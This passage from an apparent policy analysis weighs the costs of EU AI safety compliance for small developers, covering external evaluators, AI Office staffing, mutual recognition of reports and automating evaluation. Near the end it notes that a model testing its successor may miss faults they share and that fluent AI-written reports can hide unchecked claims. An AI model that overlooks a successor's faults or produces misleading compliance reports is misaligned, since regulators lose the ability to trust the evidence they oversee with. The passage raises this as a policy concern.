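Exempting small developers from external evaluation would save more, between €0.2 million and €1 million, but they have the fewest specialists of their own. A better compromise would be a public fund that pays for the evaluator when a small firm can't. According to Hashim, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that unlicensed private evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

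The AI Office could help small providers without using much staff time. Ten days of advice for each of 20 providers would take one person about a year. Soares reported that the Commission has asked for 38 more staff across the office in the 2027 budget. The Code's drafters wanted 100 in the safety team alone. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk management, would rather concentrate the office's limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. She is right about investigations, but templates, worked examples and a list of qualified evaluators would help dozens of firms without taking much time from supervision. The office should keep advice separate from enforcement, so that a firm can't later claim that an adviser approved its model.

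Mutual recognition, under which one regulator accepts a report written for another, would not help the small developer, because it reports only in the EU. The large developer would save part of its reporting costs, which make up only about 1% to 2% of its total costs. If the EU accepted a California transparency report in place of a Model Report, it would lose the detailed evidence and the assessment of manipulation. Recognising test results makes more sense than recognising whole reports, since a well-documented hacking test is as informative to a regulator in the EU as to one in California.

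Automating tests could save the small developer more than automating drafting. Even if a language model wrote every report for free, the firm would save at most €150,000. AI agents that build test environments, run attempts and sort transcripts could reduce the much larger cost of evaluation staff, and halving that cost would save up to €240,000.

In 2026, Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier proposed in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that legislators could write rules that take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. This would spare small firms, but the danger may arrive before compliance becomes cheap enough to trigger the rule. Automation can also weaken the evidence. A model that helps test its successor might miss faults they share, and fluent drafts can hide that nobody checked a claim. A small developer's engineers should still read the successful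 attacks themselves, because the firm remains liable for a misleading report whether a person or an AI wrote it.
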